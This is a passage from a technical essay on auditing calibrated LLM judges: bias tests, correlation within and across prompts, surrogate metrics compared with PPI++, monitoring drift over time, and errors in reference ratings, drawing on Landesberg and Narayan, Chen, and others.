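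Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If ten groups have no bias, independent tests at the 5% level will fail at least one of them 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.5%, and each group then needs about 1.7 times as many labels for the same power. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, since it limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups that fail. Both corrections make a biased group more likely to pass, which in an audit is often a worse mistake than a false alarm. A laboratory that can't afford larger samples for every group may therefore prefer to accept some false alarms and collect more labels wherever one occurs.

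### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan tried the audit on five language model configurations, each of which answered the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1-nano, and the reference was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per answer. They fitted the calibration to a standard configuration of Llama 3.3 70B and audited it on the other four, using a significance level of 1.25% for each test.

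Three of the four systems passed. One was the same model with the same instructions and a different random seed, so it barely tested a new regime. Another was the same model with different instructions, and the third was the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The audit correctly rejected the fourth, a deliberately confusing configuration that nobody would deploy, which had a mean residual of −0.31. Even with a spread as large as in the polished-answers example, about 18 labels would usually be enough to detect a bias of that size.

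The paper says this bias did not change the ranking, because the bad system's score of about 0.48 was well below the others' 0.75. The paper describes 0.48 as the corrected score, but it is more likely to be the score before correction. A corrected score of 0.48 would imply an uncorrected score of about 0.79, which would have put the worst system first, whereas the calibrated scores generally ranked the five systems well.

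A second experiment, on short programming problems, included a less extreme failure. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, unit tests supplied the reference, and the calibration came from GPT-4o's programs. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, the mean residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006), which Landesberg and Narayan attribute to a model's preference for its own output. However, GPT-4o's programs passed the tests 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 80.9%, a difference of 6.5 points, which matches the residual. The calibrated average was therefore the same for both models, as it would be if the judge couldn't detect that GPT-4o-mini's programs were worse. That is plausible, since the judge's average Youden's J on code was only 0.05.

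This kind of failure is also harder to detect. When the judge predicts almost nothing, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.39, so an audit with 50 labels would detect the bias about one time in five, and an audit with 200 labels about two times in three.

In the main experiment, confidence intervals around the judge's raw average never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, because the raw scores were typically off by 0.08 and the intervals were much narrower. Intervals that treated the fitted calibration as exact contained the true value only 15 to 52% of the time. A method that refitted the calibration on 2,000 resampled datasets raised this to about 95%. These figures exclude the misleading system, so they describe cases in which the calibration transfers.

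Grading all 25,000 answers with GPT-5 would cost $55. The judge's scores and 250 GPT-5 grades cost $4.05, a claimed 14-fold saving, and put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order. Averaged over all sample sizes and label budgets, the calibrated judge ordered 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the uncalibrated judge. The $4.05 doesn't include audits, and auditing each of the four new systems with 50 to 200 GPT-5 grades would reduce the saving to between 9-fold and 12-fold. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of spending the $4.05 entirely on GPT-5 grades, which would buy about 370 for each system.

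If human experts supplied the reference judgements, audits would make up a larger share of the cost, because the judge's scores would cost almost nothing by comparison. The evidence is also a weak guide to human verdicts, since GPT-5 received the same grading instructions as the judge and comes from the same company. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the residuals don't show it.

### Agreement between prompts and within them

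The mean residual concerns a system's average score, but developers also use judges to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. A calibration can pass the audit and still be of little use for choosing between those answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. Across all the answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. The correlation was only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, calculated by subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores.

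The difference comes from the prompts. Some prompts are easy, and every system answers them well. Others are hard or badly worded, and every answer scores poorly. A judge that merely recognises which prompts are easy will agree with the reference across the whole dataset without being able to rank the answers to any one of them. In these data, 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. The overall correlation is

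r = √(B_S B_Y) r_between + √(W_S W_Y) r_within

where B and W are the shares of variation between and within prompts, for the judge (S) and the reference (Y). For the total to be 0.47, the correlation between prompt averages must be about 0.53. The two terms are then 0.41 and 0.06, so a judge with no ability to compare answers to the same prompt would still have had an overall correlation of 0.41.

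Choosing the answer the judge scored highest achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have brought. This was partly because the judge used only about 20 different scores, which left two-thirds of the pairs of answers to a prompt tied. Asking it to compare two answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs and raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%. But the pairs included 500 very easy ones, and direct comparison did worse than separate scores in stricter tests with four answers and a fixed budget.

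Easy items can inflate agreement in another way. When Landesberg added answers from a deliberately bad system, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge had become no better at separating the good systems' answers. Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, all had a higher correlation overall than within prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
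|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Calibration can't repair this, because a rising curve can create ties between the answers to a prompt but can't otherwise change their order. In Landesberg's tests, such curves improved the overall correlation by about 23% but hardly affected which answers were chosen. The reference scores in those tests came with the released data and may not be human judgements, since the systems match those in Causal Judge Evaluation, where GPT-5 supplied the reference.

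Overall agreement can also overstate how well a judge compares whole systems, a use for which Landesberg considers it suitable. Some of that agreement can come from the difficulty of the prompts, which cancels out of the difference between two systems' averages when both answer the same prompts. An auditor who plans to compare systems or choose between answers should have experts judge several answers to each sampled prompt, and should check whether the judge gets the differences right.

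### When the test decides which estimate to report

Reporting the calibrated average with its narrow interval when the calibration passes an audit, and switching to a more cautious estimate when it fails, is risky because a small audit can miss biases larger than the interval's margin. In the polished-answers example, 10,000 cheap verdicts give the calibrated average a 95% interval of about ±0.007, if the calibration itself is treated as exact. An audit of 70 answers has a margin of about ±0.11. A bias between those two sizes will usually pass the audit and will usually put the truth outside the reported interval. More cheap verdicts widen this range, because they narrow the reported interval without improving the audit.

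*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) compares the surrogate index with PPI++ in simulated online experiments, where early customers' long-term outcomes are already known and everyone's short-term behaviour is available. The surrogate index relies on the short-term measures being valid, while PPI++ corrects them with the known outcomes. Where the short-term measures were valid, the surrogate index reduced the typical error by a factor of 2.9 to 5.5 compared with using the known outcomes alone, and PPI++ reduced it by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. This difference makes it tempting to use the surrogate index whenever a test allows it. Chen's test checks whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

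With 10,000 customers and a fifth of the outcomes known, the test usually missed the problem when 9–37% of the treatment's effect bypassed the short-term measure, even though that was enough to make the surrogate index's intervals unreliable. With 100,000 customers, the range fell to 3–16%. It didn't disappear, because a larger experiment makes the test more sensitive and narrows the intervals at about the same rate.

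The same thing happened with real data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. The test raised an alarm in 11% of random splits of the data. Blending the two estimates according to the test result still left a bias of 10.7%. Chen recommends choosing PPI++ in advance and treating the test as a warning, provided the known outcomes are a random sample and not too rare. In a sample of 30,000 users with few purchases, 95% intervals contained the truth only 85% of the time.

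Darmon and colleagues recommend the opposite order, diagnosing first and correcting only where needed. They prove that applying prediction-powered inference to an already adequate proxy increases its mean squared error. We can see why in the audit. If we ignore the small noise in the cheap verdicts, an uncorrected average has a mean squared error of b², and adding the mean residual replaces this with σ²/n. Correction therefore helps only if the bias is larger than σ/√n, which is about 0.055 for 70 answers.

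Both positions can be right. A company that runs thousands of experiments and wants the smallest typical error can reasonably leave small biases alone. But a laboratory that publishes one figure with an interval needs that interval to cover the true value at the stated rate, and a test that misses most biases of 0.05 can't guarantee that. It is safer to use the audit labels in the estimate whether or not the calibration passes the test.

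### Repeating the audit over time

A calibration can pass in January and fail in June because users, models or the judge itself have changed. Repeated audits raise the risk of false alarms. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Testing again after every few labels and stopping at the first significant result is also a mistake, since each test adds another chance of error. Chen's coverage figures assume a single test date fixed in advance, and frequent testing requires intervals that remain valid at any stopping time.

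Small monthly samples also raise the question of how many months to combine. Twenty labels a month would detect the bias of 0.157 only a third of the time in any one month. Four months of labels collected after the change would detect it about 86% of the time. Combining the last twelve months would dilute a recent change with old data. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a cumulative-sum chart, which avoids fixing the window. For a judge that may have become too generous, the chart updates a running total with each new residual rᵢ:

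Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ − rᵢ − k)

The allowance k, usually half the bias worth detecting, keeps the total near zero while the calibration is accurate. A steady run of negative residuals pushes the total up until it crosses an alarm level. Raising that level reduces false alarms but slows detection.

They also suggest keeping a fixed set of answers and having the judge rescore it at intervals. If the order of the scores changes, the judge has changed, for example because its supplier has updated it. This check needs no new reference judgements, but it can't detect a change in the answers that the judge receives from users or new models.

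### Errors in the reference

An audit treats the reference judgements as the truth, but experts disagree. If their errors are random and average zero, they add noise to the residuals, and the audit needs more answers to reach the same precision. With a fixed budget of B ratings and k ratings per answer, the mean residual has a variance of (kσ² + σₑ²)/B, where σ² is the variance of the residuals without rating error and σₑ² is the variance of one rating's error. This is smallest when k is 1, so it is better to rate more answers once each than fewer answers several times.

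Estimating the error rate still requires some repeat judgements. If two experts each misjudge 5% of answers independently, they will disagree on 9.5% of them, so the disagreement rate gives an estimate of the error rate. Errors in yes-or-no verdicts also shift the average. With a 5% error rate in both directions, a model that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 86% of the time. METR used human patches for a related purpose, to measure how often maintainers reject work that their projects had accepted. Landesberg and Narayan never had GPT-5 grade the same answer twice, so the noise in their reference is unknown.

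Raters can also change their standards. An auditor can check for this by mixing some answers from the old regime into each new batch without telling the raters. If the residuals on the old answers have moved too, the raters' standards have changed, and the calibration may be sound.

#### Raters who don't represent the users

The available raters may differ from the people whose opinions matter. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine human ratings from an unrepresentative sample with ratings from a language model that imitates people of various backgrounds. One statistical model predicts human ratings from the artificial ones, and a second gives more weight to the kinds of raters and outputs that are underrepresented in the sample. The estimate is valid if either model is good enough.

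An invented example shows why one is sufficient. Younger people approve of 70% of a model's answers and older people of 40%. The users are half young and half old, so the true approval rate is 55%, but 80% of the raters are young and their raw average is 64%. A doubly robust estimate takes the average predicted rating for the users and adds the weighted average error of the predictions among the raters. Suppose the prediction is 60% for everyone, which is wrong, and the weights are right. The estimate is

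0.60 + 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.60) + 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.60) = 0.55

If the predictions are right and the weights are wrong, the predicted average is 0.55 and the errors add nothing. If the prediction is 60% for everyone and the errors are unweighted, the estimate is 0.64, the same as the raw average. The method also can't correct for a difference between raters and users that neither model includes.

#### Raters whom the answers mislead

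Sometimes the hidden variable misleads the experts as well as the grader. Suppose that in both regimes of the polished-answers example, experts accept half of the polished wrong answers, whatever the grader's verdict. They would call 70% of the new model's answers correct. The calibration, fitted to the same experts' verdicts in the old regime, would estimate 69.7%. The mean residual would be almost zero, so the audit would pass however many answers it included, even though only 50% of the new model's answers are correct.

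Adding more raters of the same kind doesn't help, because they make the same mistake. The laboratory needs a stricter reference for at least some answers, such as running the code, checking each cited source or giving the expert several hours instead of several minutes. It can also plant answers it knows are wrong, in plain and polished versions, and count how often the experts accept them. Good style doesn't always mislead experts. The Polish examiners praised the style of the models' exam answers but still rejected them.

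### After a failed audit

The laboratory can recalibrate, narrow its claim or go back to reference judgements. The simplest recalibration adds the mean residual to the calibrated average. In the polished-answers example, this lowers the estimate from 0.657 to 0.50, with a margin of about ±0.11 from 70 labels. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to refit the calibration with labels from the new system, because adding a constant corrects the average but leaves errors for particular kinds of answer.

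Correcting a calibration by the audit's mean residual only when the audit fails exaggerates the bias. If the true bias is −0.05 and the audit has 70 labels, the audit fails only when the mean residual is at least 0.11 from zero, so every correction is more than twice as large as it should be, and a few have the wrong sign. Estimating the bias from a fresh sample reduces this exaggeration. A refitted calibration also needs new labels for its next audit, because refitting brings the mean residual on the old labels close to zero.

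The laboratory could limit its claim to the groups that passed. The mean residual for plain answers was −0.014, so it could report accuracy on those and make no claim about the other 80% of the output. If it chose the group after seeing the residuals, it should confirm the result on new labels. When the labelled sample is too unrepresentative for reweighting to fix, Darmon and colleagues similarly suggest restricting the target population, collecting labels where they are missing, or reporting how the conclusion changes under different assumptions.

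Landesberg and Narayan allow a laboratory to keep a ranking while withdrawing the absolute scores. Keeping the ranking is safe only if the difference between the systems' biases is smaller than the gap between their scores. In the polished-answers example, the calibrated scores put the worse model first, so the laboratory would have to withdraw the ranking too.

Estimating accuracy from expert verdicts alone requires no assumption about the judge. If accuracy is near 50%, a margin of ±5 points requires about 385 expert verdicts. Combining expert verdicts with the judge's through PPI++ reduces that number to about 310 in this example, and the estimate remains valid if the judge changes again.
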